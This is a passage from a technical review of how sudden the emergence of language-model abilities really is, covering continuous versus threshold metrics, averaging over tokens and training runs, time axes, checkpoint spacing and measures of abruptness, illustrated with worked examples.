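Here p is the probability the model gives an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

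All three metrics had a turning point at about the same loss. The Brier score improved before that point, but it only fell towards 0.75, which a model can achieve by spreading its probability evenly across the answer options. Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

They also applied this reasoning to the 2023 mirage paper, in which jumps on four tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that paper divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on those tasks, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models would have been a shift from bad guesses to neutral ones. This is a good point, but it depends on their guess about the calculation.

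### How far the axis explains the tipping point

Plotting against pretraining loss changes the shape of a curve because loss falls more and more slowly during training. Suppose the loss after D billion tokens is 1.8 + 2 × D^(−0.3), and accuracy stays at 25% until the loss reaches 2.2, then rises by 10 points for each further drop of 0.1 nats.

| Pretraining loss | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
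| 3.0 | 5 billion | 25% |
| 2.2 | 214 billion | 25% |
| 2.1 | 558 billion | 35% |
| 2.0 | 2,154 billion | 45% |

On a graph against loss, the plateau takes up 80% of the axis between 3.0 and 2.0, followed by a straight climb. The plateau takes up only about 10% of the same stretch when the graph is against tokens, and the climb is fast at first and then slow. The climb has a relative width of about 2.4, so it is a very gradual transition by the standard used earlier for induction.

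A constant score is flat against any axis, so the choice of axis cannot create the plateau. Du and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that MMLU performance started improving late, but not that it jumped. They describe performance after the turning point as climbing gradually.

Loss is a practical choice of axis because, in Du and colleagues' data, models of different sizes fell on one curve when plotted against loss, but on separate curves for most tasks when plotted against computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had earlier plotted MMLU against perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text, and warned that differences in training data complicate comparisons between model families. Du and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their loss value of 2.2 depends on their training text and tokenizer.

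### The answer options and the exam format

All three of Du and colleagues' metrics compare the right option with the wrong ones. The probability of the right option is its share of the total probability given to the listed options, so it can stay at 25% while the model's loss on the right answer falls. Du and colleagues rescored the answers with continuous metrics but kept the comparison with wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues say makes multiple-choice results hard to predict. Du and colleagues had a reason to keep it, since the losses on right and wrong options can fall together.

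Dividing by four options also makes small improvements easier to see. By the softmax formula used earlier for attention, the right option has a share of 25% when its score equals those of the other three. A lead of 0.1 raises the share to 27%, 0.5 to 35% and 1 to 48%. By comparison, a lead of 1 would raise the probability of one token among 50,257 only from 0.002% to 0.005%. MMLU has enough questions to detect a change of one or two points, and each answer is a single letter, so answer length cannot cause a delay either. A steady improvement in telling right options from wrong ones would probably have shown up before the turning point.

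It is less clear what the models lacked before that point. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose that much of it was practice with the multiple-choice format. They fine-tuned 56 finished models, of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Several older models that had scored around chance on MMLU gained ten points or more. With more of this training, the apparent emergence gradually disappeared, and performance became predictable from much smaller models.

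Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that the choice of metric does not explain the late start on MMLU. They argue that a model may know an answer long before it can match it to the correct letter. To support this, they turned two other benchmarks into lettered multiple-choice questions. For the same amount of training compute, newer models did no better than older ones on the original benchmarks, but did better on the lettered versions, as they did on MMLU.

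But fine-tuning changes the model, so it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. That is a bigger concern for mathematics, where the fine-tuning used about 600,000 worked problems, than for the exam questions. Du and colleagues' results also give a reason to doubt the format explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. If their models answered both tests by letter, format alone cannot explain why MMLU started improving late. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is simply harder. Fine-tuning a series of checkpoints from one run would be a better test than comparing finished models.

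Du and colleagues' turning point is also a different event from the phase change reported in 2022. Their first checkpoint came at around 43 billion tokens, long after induction heads normally form. MMLU tests knowledge as well as use of the prompt, so late improvement on it is weak evidence of when in-context learning began.

### Exact match and log-probability on the same prompts

The cleanest comparison would measure both exact match and the log-probability of the right and wrong answers on the same few-shot prompts at every checkpoint of one training run. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 do this. Yin and Steinhardt, and Şahin and colleagues, report accuracy on their few-shot tasks during training but compute their continuous metrics on other texts. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed log-probability and accuracy on the same questions, including at checkpoints of the Pythia, OLMo and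 Amber models, but they report how strongly each metric correlates with compute, not how abruptly it changes.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter version, with thirty prompts for each measure. Some labels occurred twice in the prompts and others only once. The study recorded the model's top choice and the margin, a continuous measure of how far ahead the label was.

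When a label had occurred twice, both models made it their top choice at every checkpoint, so accuracy would be flat at its maximum. At the smaller model's first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, the margin was only 0.11 and still had plenty of room to grow. Disabling 16 heads that detect repeated tokens lowered the margin to −1.96.

The smaller model also became less likely to give a label that had occurred only once, doing so on 60% of prompts at 315 billion tokens and 13% at 839 billion. With thirty prompts, the drop is too large to be noise, but the study tested no checkpoint in between, so the change could have taken anywhere from a few billion to five hundred billion tokens. The study also tested six checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and all six performed at chance.

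## Averaging over tokens, tasks and runs

Few-shot accuracy is averaged over many prompts, and loss is also an average, usually over thousands of tokens or more. Switching from accuracy to loss removes the threshold but not the smoothing that comes from averaging.

### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model's loss on each token falls once, along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Each drop is spread over time with a standard deviation of 1.8 units, so it goes from 10% to 90% complete in 4.4 units. The centres of the drops vary across tokens, following a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 18.

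In the average over all tokens, the two kinds of spread combine in the same way as independent errors:

√(1.8² + 18²) = 18.1

| Curve | Standard deviation | Width | Relative width | Steepest fall per time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.8 | 4.4 | 0.04 | 25% of the drop |
| Average over tokens | 18.1 | 46 | 0.46 | 2.2% of the drop |

The average takes about ten times as long to drop as any single token does. Even at time 100, when the average falls fastest, only about one token in ten is between 10% and 90% of the way through its drop. The rest are on the plateau before or after their drop.

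The average also shows very little about how sudden the individual drops are. If each drop were instantaneous, the standard deviation of the average would be 18.0 instead of 18.1. If each were five times as wide, it would be 20.1, only 11% more.

When the total loss covers only a few tokens, the drop from learning each one remains visible. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task with 16 output tokens. Its total loss had sharp drops separated by plateaus, and each drop came from learning a single output token.

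The shape of the average depends on when the drops happen. Language-model loss often falls roughly as a power law of training time, and sudden drops can produce that shape too. Suppose skill number k comes up in training with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and the model learns each skill suddenly, at a time inversely proportional to its frequency. The loss that remains comes from the skills not yet learned, and it falls as

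loss ∝ t^(−α / (α + 1))

With α = 1, the model learns the tenth skill at time 100 and the twentieth at time 400, and the remaining loss roughly halves between those times. The tenth skill removes about a tenth of the remaining loss and the hundredth about a hundredth, so the steps soon become too small to see. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) derives this exponent for a model that learns skills in stages. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) similarly derives a power law from sudden drops. Both derivations are idealised, and the second assumes that learning one thing does not interfere with learning another. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) makes the more general point that step-like drops can add up to any decreasing curve.

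### Loss curves of single tokens

To find out whether real language models learn this way, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens. They used the same tokens, each in its original context, at every checkpoint, and fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss:

loss at time t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

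Here Δ is the size of the drop, τ is the time at its centre (the token's learning time), and λ is its sharpness. The drop takes 4.39 / λ to go from 10% to 90% complete, so the drops in the example above have λ = 1. Wang and colleagues also allowed Δ to be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises during training.

They then tried to rebuild the total loss from the learning times alone. They lined up the drops by their centres and averaged them to get one typical "pulse", g, which describes how fast a token's loss falls before, during and after its learning time. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, the rate at which the average loss falls should be about

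rate at time t ≈ ∫ p(τ) × g(t − τ) dτ

This is the calculation behind the worked example, with measured learning times in place of the normal distribution.

Most of the study's more than 110 training runs compare separate models rather than follow one model through training: fifty vary the amount of training data, and sixty vary model size, up to about 6 billion parameters. The main evidence on training time comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. In that run, the reconstructed rate at which the loss fell closely matched the actual rate. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, with learning times that roughly followed a power law. Wang and colleagues repeated the reconstruction for 19-million-parameter models with four combinations of training data and tokenizer, and it accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate.

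The model also learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and code later than general web text. For each token, Wang and colleagues found the shortest context with which the model reached 90% of its full-context performance. On average, the model learned tokens that needed a longer context later, and this trend continued to contexts of more than 256 tokens. So a model may keep learning new uses of long contexts well after the early jump in the in-context learning score, as Olsson and colleagues suspected when they warned against reading too much into the flat score.

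### Do sigmoid fits assume the steps they find?

Fitting a sigmoid to each token's loss partly builds in the step shape, which is a plateau, a fall and another plateau. The fit still measures how sharp the fall is, because a loss that declined evenly over the whole run would get a small λ and a very wide curve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shape is an assumption, writing that they use the sigmoid "not to claim exact logistic dynamics" but to extract each token's main drop from noisy data.

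The close match with the total loss is weak evidence that individual drops are steep. In the worked example, making every drop five times as wide changed the width of the average by only 11%. Fitted curves can also reproduce the average well even when each one has the wrong shape, as long as their errors cancel out.

The similarity of the pulses is also less informative than it looks. After alignment, the average pulse for each of seven types of text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical shape. But the slope of any sigmoid is the same bell-shaped curve, stretched or squeezed. If the researchers calculated the pulses from the fitted sigmoids, as their formula suggests, much of the similarity was guaranteed.

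Raw curves are better evidence, and the 50 examples that Wang and colleagues show, five from each of ten stretches of training, have visible plateaus and drops. However, they picked examples with a strong signal, so the curves may be clearer than those of typical tokens. Results on an artificial arithmetic task are more convincing. Each question had 23 possible answers, one of them correct. The loss on most sampled questions stayed near the level of guessing, then fell within a limited stretch of training and ended near zero, while the average loss over all questions fell almost in a straight line during most of training.

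Wang and colleagues fitted only a sigmoid to single tokens. A stronger test on ordinary text would also fit other shapes to the same tokens, such as a power law or two smaller drops, and check whether the sigmoid predicts held-out checkpoints better. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) made a similar comparison for people, using 25,280 learning curves from four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements per curve. Several power laws joined end to end fitted the curves significantly better than one smooth power law, even after a correction for the extra complexity.

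Wang and colleagues also used learning times to reweight training data. From step 2,000, they trained a model on a mixture that gave more weight to texts with many tokens that an earlier run had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The model's validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. Learning times therefore contain useful information about the order of learning, but the method could work equally well if each token's loss fell gradually.

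### Changes hidden within a single token's loss

One token can depend on several skills. To get the tens digit of 47 + 38, a model must add 4 and 3 and carry a 1 from the units. If it learns the two skills at different times, the loss on that digit combines two changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to separate such changes, which splits the change in loss by example and by direction in weight space.

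All of a model's weights together specify a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. Between two checkpoints, movement along a direction b changes the loss on an example by about

contribution of b ≈ (slope of the loss along b) × (distance moved along b) + a correction for curvature

Moving the weights in one direction might lower a token's loss by 0.30 nats while moving them in another raises it by 0.25. The loss then falls by only 0.05, so the token's ordinary loss curve barely changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss had the highest curvature, adding new ones as training went on. For each direction, they added up the contributions to each token's loss over time and grouped tokens whose resulting curves changed in similar ways.

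The first test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that added pairs of three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, but it did not separate the tokens that needed a carry. The highest share of such tokens in any group was 51%, which is little better than chance because about half of the tens and hundreds digits in random sums need a carry. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. One of the first two directions isolated the thousands digit, and the other produced a group in which 90% of the tokens needed a carry.

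The average loss levelled off around step 1,000. None of the groups based on ordinary loss had its main break after that point, compared with 35.5% of the POLCA groups.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that mostly correspond to grammar. One contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases in apposition, which rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss moved the opposite way on similar phrases that were not in apposition, such as items in a list. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group they could describe with one or two parts of speech. For the groups they show, the ordinary loss curves stayed smooth, and grouping by ordinary loss revealed breaks only very early in training.

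These results are less direct evidence of sudden learning than single-token losses. The model's predictions depend on all directions at once, so a sharp change along one of them may never appear in its behaviour. The rule for locating a break picks the point where a curve bends most, and even a smooth curve has such a point. POLCA also produces a separate set of groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to find one in which 97% of the tokens involve carrying. Before grouping, the researchers removed tokens whose loss rose along the direction being analysed. In the arithmetic test, this removed nearly half the tokens. They accept that the best choice of directions is an open question, and they tested only small models.

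### Why in-context learning still shows in the total loss

Many new abilities are too narrow to affect the average loss visibly. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average falls by 0.0005 nats. In-context learning visibly lowers the average loss because many tokens improve during the same short period of training.

In the worked example, suppose a tenth of the tokens have drops centred on time 100, while the other centres are spread out as before. At time 100, the average then falls by about 4.5% of its total drop per time unit, compared with 2.2% without the synchronised group. The curve would have a brief steep stretch but otherwise look smooth.

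Loss curves normally flatten as training goes on, but Olsson and colleagues saw theirs become steeper again during the phase change, and only there. They call this a bump, although the loss does not rise. For small models, the bump was also where the loss first diverged from that of a one-layer model, which had no bump. They argue that a change visible in an average over so many tokens must be widespread, and note that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would be microscopic on the same curve.

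To see which tokens changed, they compared losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the passage. They then plotted two tokens over the course of training:

- The loss on "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", fell dramatically during the window. The phrase had occurred before, so the model could copy its ending.
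- The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because of the copying error described earlier.

The bump is therefore the net effect of changes in loss across tokens. If the loss on one token falls by 2 nats and the loss on another rises by 1, their average falls by 0.5. Averaging can hide a rise in loss as well as a sudden drop.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a longer-lasting case in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. In the test, the model has to choose between two names to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Accuracy fell below chance early in training and later recovered. Over the same period, the average loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

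### Averaging over training runs

Researchers often repeat a training run with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and sometimes the order of the data, and then average the results. This reduces noise, but it also smooths any jump whose timing varies between runs. Suppose ten runs each go from 0% to 100% accuracy almost instantly, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000, and so on up to step 100,000. Their average rises in ten increments of 10 percentage points, with a transition width of 80,000 steps. The average at any step is the share of runs that have jumped so far, not the accuracy of any one model.

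Baherwani and colleagues found this kind of variation in real language models. They tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to complete a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, but the jump came at different points in training in different runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

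Baherwani and colleagues present this as evidence that thresholds don't create the jumps, because probability is a continuous metric. But probability can rise much more abruptly than the loss on the same token falls, as in the earlier log-odds example, so the loss may have started falling well before the jump. Their causal experiment is stronger evidence of a real change inside the model. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right answer.

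The timing of the jump also varied between examples of the same task within one run, so the task average would rise more gradually than the curve for a single prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, different copying prompts relied on many of the same heads. The sets of important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, even when the prompts' jumps came at different steps.

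Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the loss on the same token fell at similar times in three runs with different seeds. The two results are compatible, since Wang and colleagues showed selected tokens in a larger model, and other skills may vary more. Aoyama and colleagues could predict the onset of induction heads fairly well. If that onset varies little between seeds, averaging over runs will blur it less than it blurs the digit-copying task.

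*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found the same effect across model sizes. Among hundreds of small models trained on addition, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose more smoothly. The researchers also made 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter language model, randomly reset the final attention layer and output layer of each, and trained each on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. An average would fall between the groups and describe few of the models. The copies also formed two groups when scored by loss, so the accuracy threshold did not cause the split.

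Psychologists have the same problem with averages. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces warnings about group averages to the 1930s and describes how averaging hides the speed at which many animals go from novice to expert. *Revisiting Hebb* makes the same objection to studies of human memory, where averages show gradual improvement with repetition but individuals may not learn gradually.

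One remedy is to plot every run separately. Another is to align the runs at their jumps before averaging, as Wang and colleagues did with tokens. Alignment can mislead in the opposite direction, because lining up noisy curves at their steepest points can make random fluctuations look like a shared jump.

### Text statistics that shift together

Other measurements sometimes change abruptly while the average loss stays smooth. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated text with the model and marked each word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

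Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, several statistics changed together. The average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong also counted the correct and incorrect words in each 21-word window of the text, and two measures of the distribution of these counts had sharp peaks or dips in the same period. The training and validation losses showed no such change. The researchers conclude that the model reorganised internally, and argue that the choice of metric cannot explain these changes because their statistics are continuous and independent.

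Both parts of that argument are weak. The model generated text by choosing the most probable character, so a small change in probability could change which character it chose. Marking whole words as correct or incorrect adds a second threshold, so the statistics can jump for the same reason exact match can.

They also all come from the same text and the same marking of words. One of them is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. If each of the 21 words in a window is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

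- dispersion of correct words = 21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p
- dispersion of incorrect words = 21p(1 − p) / 21(1 − p) = p

As p rises from 5% to 90%, the first falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Hong and Hong report a flip in these directions and interpret it as a change from scattered to regular word use. An increase in the share of correct words would produce the same flip even if how regularly the model places them didn't change. This calculation doesn't explain the brief reversal they saw during the transition, which may be a real effect.

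The researchers tested one small model design on one dataset, and acknowledge that they did not connect the statistics to changes inside the network. Plotting the loss on each character of words such as "you" would help show whether the model learned those words suddenly or whether the jump came from the way it generated text.

### What a smooth average leaves open

A smooth curve under a continuous metric does not prove that a model learned gradually, because averaging can hide sudden changes, just as thresholds can create the appearance of them. The smooth edit-distance curves for arithmetic in the 2023 mirage paper therefore do not show that performance on each question, or each digit, improved smoothly.

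A smooth average also doesn't prove that sudden changes lie underneath. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) identifies three mechanisms that produce learning curves of the same shape, and concludes that the learning system's structure can't be inferred from the curve alone. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) offers a rival explanation for power-law loss curves. In its model, the softmax that produces the output probabilities can make the loss fall roughly as the inverse cube root of training time, even without the wide range of common and rare patterns that the skill-by-skill account relies on. To choose between these explanations, researchers need loss curves for single tokens from single runs, with checkpoints close enough together to show how long each drop takes.

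## The time axis, checkpoint spacing and numerical measures of abruptness

A training curve also depends on its horizontal axis and on which checkpoints the developers saved. These choices don't affect the model, but they can change how long a transition seems to take and sometimes whether it is visible.

### Linear and logarithmic time

In the large models that Olsson and colleagues analysed, the phase change happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is only 1–2% of the run, so it would look almost vertical on a linear axis. They plotted these models on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of training time the same width. The regular checkpoints run from step 32 to step 131,072, which is twelve doublings, and the phase change fills about one of them, or 8% of the axis.

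The graphs for the small models use a linear time axis. Their training runs stopped at about 10 billion tokens, so a change between 1 and 3 billion tokens takes up a fifth of the axis. The same kind of event would look at least ten times as steep on a linear axis for the large models, mostly because their runs were longer.

The slope on a logarithmic axis equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the time elapsed:

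d score / d ln t = t × (d score / dt)

A logarithmic axis flattens early changes and steepens late ones. If a score rises at a constant rate throughout training, half of the rise falls within the last doubling, so on a logarithmic axis the curve seems to rise sharply at the end. A score that instead gains the same amount with each doubling makes ten-twelfths of its gain in the first quarter of a run of twelve doublings, so on a linear axis it seems to jump early and then level off.

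A transition fills a smaller share of a linear axis as the run gets longer, as in the first worked example. Its share of a logarithmic axis is no more reliable, because such an axis has no zero and the share therefore depends on where the plot starts. Starting at step 1 instead of step 32 would add five doublings and reduce the phase change's share of the axis from 8% to 6%.

A linear axis shows how many tests will fall within a transition, which is useful to someone who tests a model every thousand steps. A logarithmic axis is better for comparing runs in which the same transition comes at very different times, because on it transitions with the same relative width look equally steep wherever they occur.

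Some findings hold whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic. Olsson and colleagues ranked their models by how fast the loss was falling and found that the order reversed at the phase change. They measured the slope against the logarithm of training tokens. Switching to a linear axis would divide every model's slope at a given token count by the same number, so the ranking would stay the same.

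### Steps, tokens and loss

Training time can also be measured in steps or tokens, and the choice can change which run appears to form induction heads first. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 1,024-token contexts and different batch sizes, using three random seeds for some of the settings. Induction heads began to form at about step 3,200 with 16 sequences per batch, and at about step 810 with 512. By those steps, the model with smaller batches had seen about 53 million tokens and the one with larger batches about 426 million. Larger batches therefore make induction heads appear earlier in steps but later in tokens. Steps are the natural unit for measuring how many weight updates the model needs, and tokens for how much text it needs.

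Researchers can also plot an ability against the model's loss, as Du and colleagues did, or against perplexity. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* used perplexity for checkpoints of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models were trained with different batch sizes and numbers of steps, so comparing them by step is hard. When plotted against perplexity, few-shot performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks followed a similar path regardless of model size.

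A loss axis is less suitable for judging how abruptly in-context learning appears. In-context learning itself lowers the loss, so the axis stretches out the period when it emerges and makes the rise look more gradual.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

Between 1 and 3 billion tokens, Olsson and colleagues' small models have about 40 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. The large models' checkpoints come at doublings of the step count, at about 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. For the two largest models, the number of tokens per step increased after the 2.15-billion-token checkpoint, so the next one may have come later than 4.3 billion.

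Suppose a score jumps instantaneously somewhere between 2.15 and 4.3 billion tokens. A straight line between the two checkpoints passes 10% of the change at about 2.4 billion tokens and 90% at about 4.1 billion, so the jump appears to be 1.7 billion tokens wide, with a relative width of 0.53. Any instantaneous jump will give the same relative width if the token count doubles between the two checkpoints. The rough figure of 0.67 given earlier for the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not much above that minimum. The large models' checkpoints can therefore rule out a slow change, but they are too far apart to measure how fast it was.

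Wide spacing also makes unrelated changes more likely to seem simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous changes are weaker evidence of a connection when there are only 15 points in time. If two unrelated changes were each equally likely to fall in any of the 14 gaps between those points, they would share a gap one time in 14. With the small models' 200 checkpoints, the chance is about one in 200. Seeing the changes coincide in six large models is more convincing than seeing it in one, but much of the evidence that they happen together still comes from the small models.

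Sparse checkpoints can fail to separate two changes in grammar learning. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Attention between grammatically related words rose first, and accuracy on a grammar test rose later. The researchers also examined five public BERT runs with sparser checkpoints. Both changes seem to happen within the first 20,000 steps of those runs, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show their timing.

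Some public models have no usable checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. Aoyama and Wilcox excluded BLOOM for the same reason. Pythia has earlier checkpoints, at about 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6 billion tokens, but only a few of them fall around the transition.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how training on one token affects the loss on another. The researchers estimated this influence by making many small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and measuring whether the losses on the two tokens rose and fell together. They saw signs in the public Pythia checkpoints that the model was learning induction, but the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to show the details. They therefore trained the 14-million-parameter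 version again, saving it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The new run used the same dataset in a different order and on different hardware, so it was not an exact copy of the original.

They tested the new checkpoints on random sequences that each repeated once. The influence between repeated tokens in different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then stabilised, while the influence between tokens in the unrepeated halves did not. The induction scores of a few heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. The more closely spaced checkpoints could show this order, but the two changes might have seemed simultaneous in the public checkpoints.

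Lee and colleagues also trained a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same starting parameters, giving repeated patterns four times their usual weight during different 500-step windows. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Adding it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, and in one case they had formed by about step 5,000. Adding it near the start delayed them or stopped them from forming properly. An entire 500-step window could fall between two checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

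Checkpoints can be spaced better without using more storage. Getting ten checkpoints into a transition that runs from step 900 to step 1,500, like the induction head in the first worked example, requires saving one each time the step count grows by 5%. From step 100 to step 100,000, this schedule takes about 135 checkpoints, fewer than Pythia's 154. It works even if nobody knows in advance when the transition will happen.

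### Numerical measures of abruptness

Researchers can measure how sudden a change is by its 10–90% width or by the sharpness of a fitted sigmoid. They also use three measures that need no fitted curve.

**Maximum slope** is the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints divided by the time between them. It uses only two points, so noise can easily distort it. Its value also depends on the units of time.

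**The break point** is the time at which the slope increases most. Chen and colleagues define it for a metric f and an interval Δ as the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The break point marks the start of a rise, while the maximum slope marks its steepest part. For a loss that starts to fall, the sign has to be reversed. The break point shows when the change starts but doesn't measure how abrupt it is.

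**The emergence score** comes from BIG-Bench, the benchmark collection discussed earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to look for possible emergent abilities in every combination of task, metric and model family. For results y₁, y₂ and so on, in order of model size, it is

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbours)

The score is positive if the highest result comes after the lowest. A big jump among small changes gives a high score, because the jump increases the numerator but barely affects the median. Schaeffer and colleagues treated a high score as only a hint of emergence. By this score, at most five of the benchmark's preferred metrics showed possible emergence, one more than on Wei's hand-annotated list.

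*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a companion measure, linearity, that replaces the median of the squares with their mean. A single big jump greatly increases the mean, which lowers the score. A perfectly straight line scores the number of gaps between results on both measures.

### One series under four measures

The following invented series gives an attention head's prefix-matching score at eleven checkpoints.

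| Step (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The next table shows the measures for all eleven checkpoints, then for every second one, starting from either the first or the second. The last row uses all eleven on a logarithmic time axis. The interval Δ for the break point is the gap between checkpoints in the first three rows and one doubling in the last.

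| Checkpoints | 10–90% width | Maximum slope | Break point | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 2,580 steps | 0.30 per 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 40 |
| 1,000, 3,000 … 11,000 | 2,890 steps | 0.30 per 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 11 |
| 2,000, 4,000 … 10,000 | 3,460 steps | 0.19 per 1,000 steps | 4,000 | 3.2 |
| All eleven, log time | 0.62 doublings | 1.35 per doubling | 4,000 | 40 |

Dropping half the checkpoints makes the rise look wider. Its relative width grows from 0.43 to 0.48 or 0.57, depending on which half remains. The maximum slope stays the same in the second row only because two of the remaining checkpoints happen to be at the start and end of the steepest part.

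The emergence score changes far more. With all eleven checkpoints, this series scores four times as high as a straight line, which would score 10. With only the five checkpoints at even-numbered thousands, it scores 3.2, while a straight line would score 4. The same head therefore seems to develop either very suddenly or less suddenly than a straight line, depending on which checkpoints are included.

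The emergence score also depends on how long the run continues. Suppose the researchers train for another 10,000 steps and save ten more checkpoints, and the model's score alternates between 0.81 and 0.815. The median difference falls to 0.005 and the emergence score rises to about 160, although the original rise hasn't changed. If more than half of the differences were exactly zero, the emergence score would be infinite.

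Switching to logarithmic time leaves the emergence score at 40, because its formula uses the order of the checkpoints but not the time between them. Saving checkpoints only at doublings (steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000) would lower the score to 26.

The maximum slope depends on the axis. In ordinary time, the rise is equally steep from step 5,000 to 6,000 and from 6,000 to 7,000. In logarithmic time, the second stretch is steeper, because the same gain happens over a smaller fraction of a doubling. The break point moves earlier in logarithmic time, from step 5,000 to 4,000, but mostly because the interval is wider. An interval of 3,000 steps on the linear axis would also move it to 4,000.

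For training curves, the 10–90% width is probably the most useful of the four measures, provided researchers also report the gap between checkpoints. If the score rises steadily, the 10% and 90% marks each lie between two known checkpoints, which makes the error easy to bound. The emergence score is hard to compare even between two runs of the same model if their checkpoints differ.

### When induction heads count as having emerged

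Claims about when induction heads emerge also depend on these measures, because researchers need a rule for picking one point on a rising curve. Aoyama and colleagues took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve, for the early plateau, the rise and the later plateau. They defined emergence as the point where the first two lines meet. Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier used the first checkpoint where the score exceeded a cutoff, a rule they considered less sensitive to small fluctuations than Chen and colleagues' break point.

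Applied to the invented series, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Emergence point |
|---|---|
| First join of three fitted lines | Step 4,860 |
| Largest increase in slope | Step 5,000 |
| First checkpoint above 0.2 | Step 6,000 |
| First checkpoint above 0.5 | Step 7,000 |
| First checkpoint above 0.75 | Step 8,000 |

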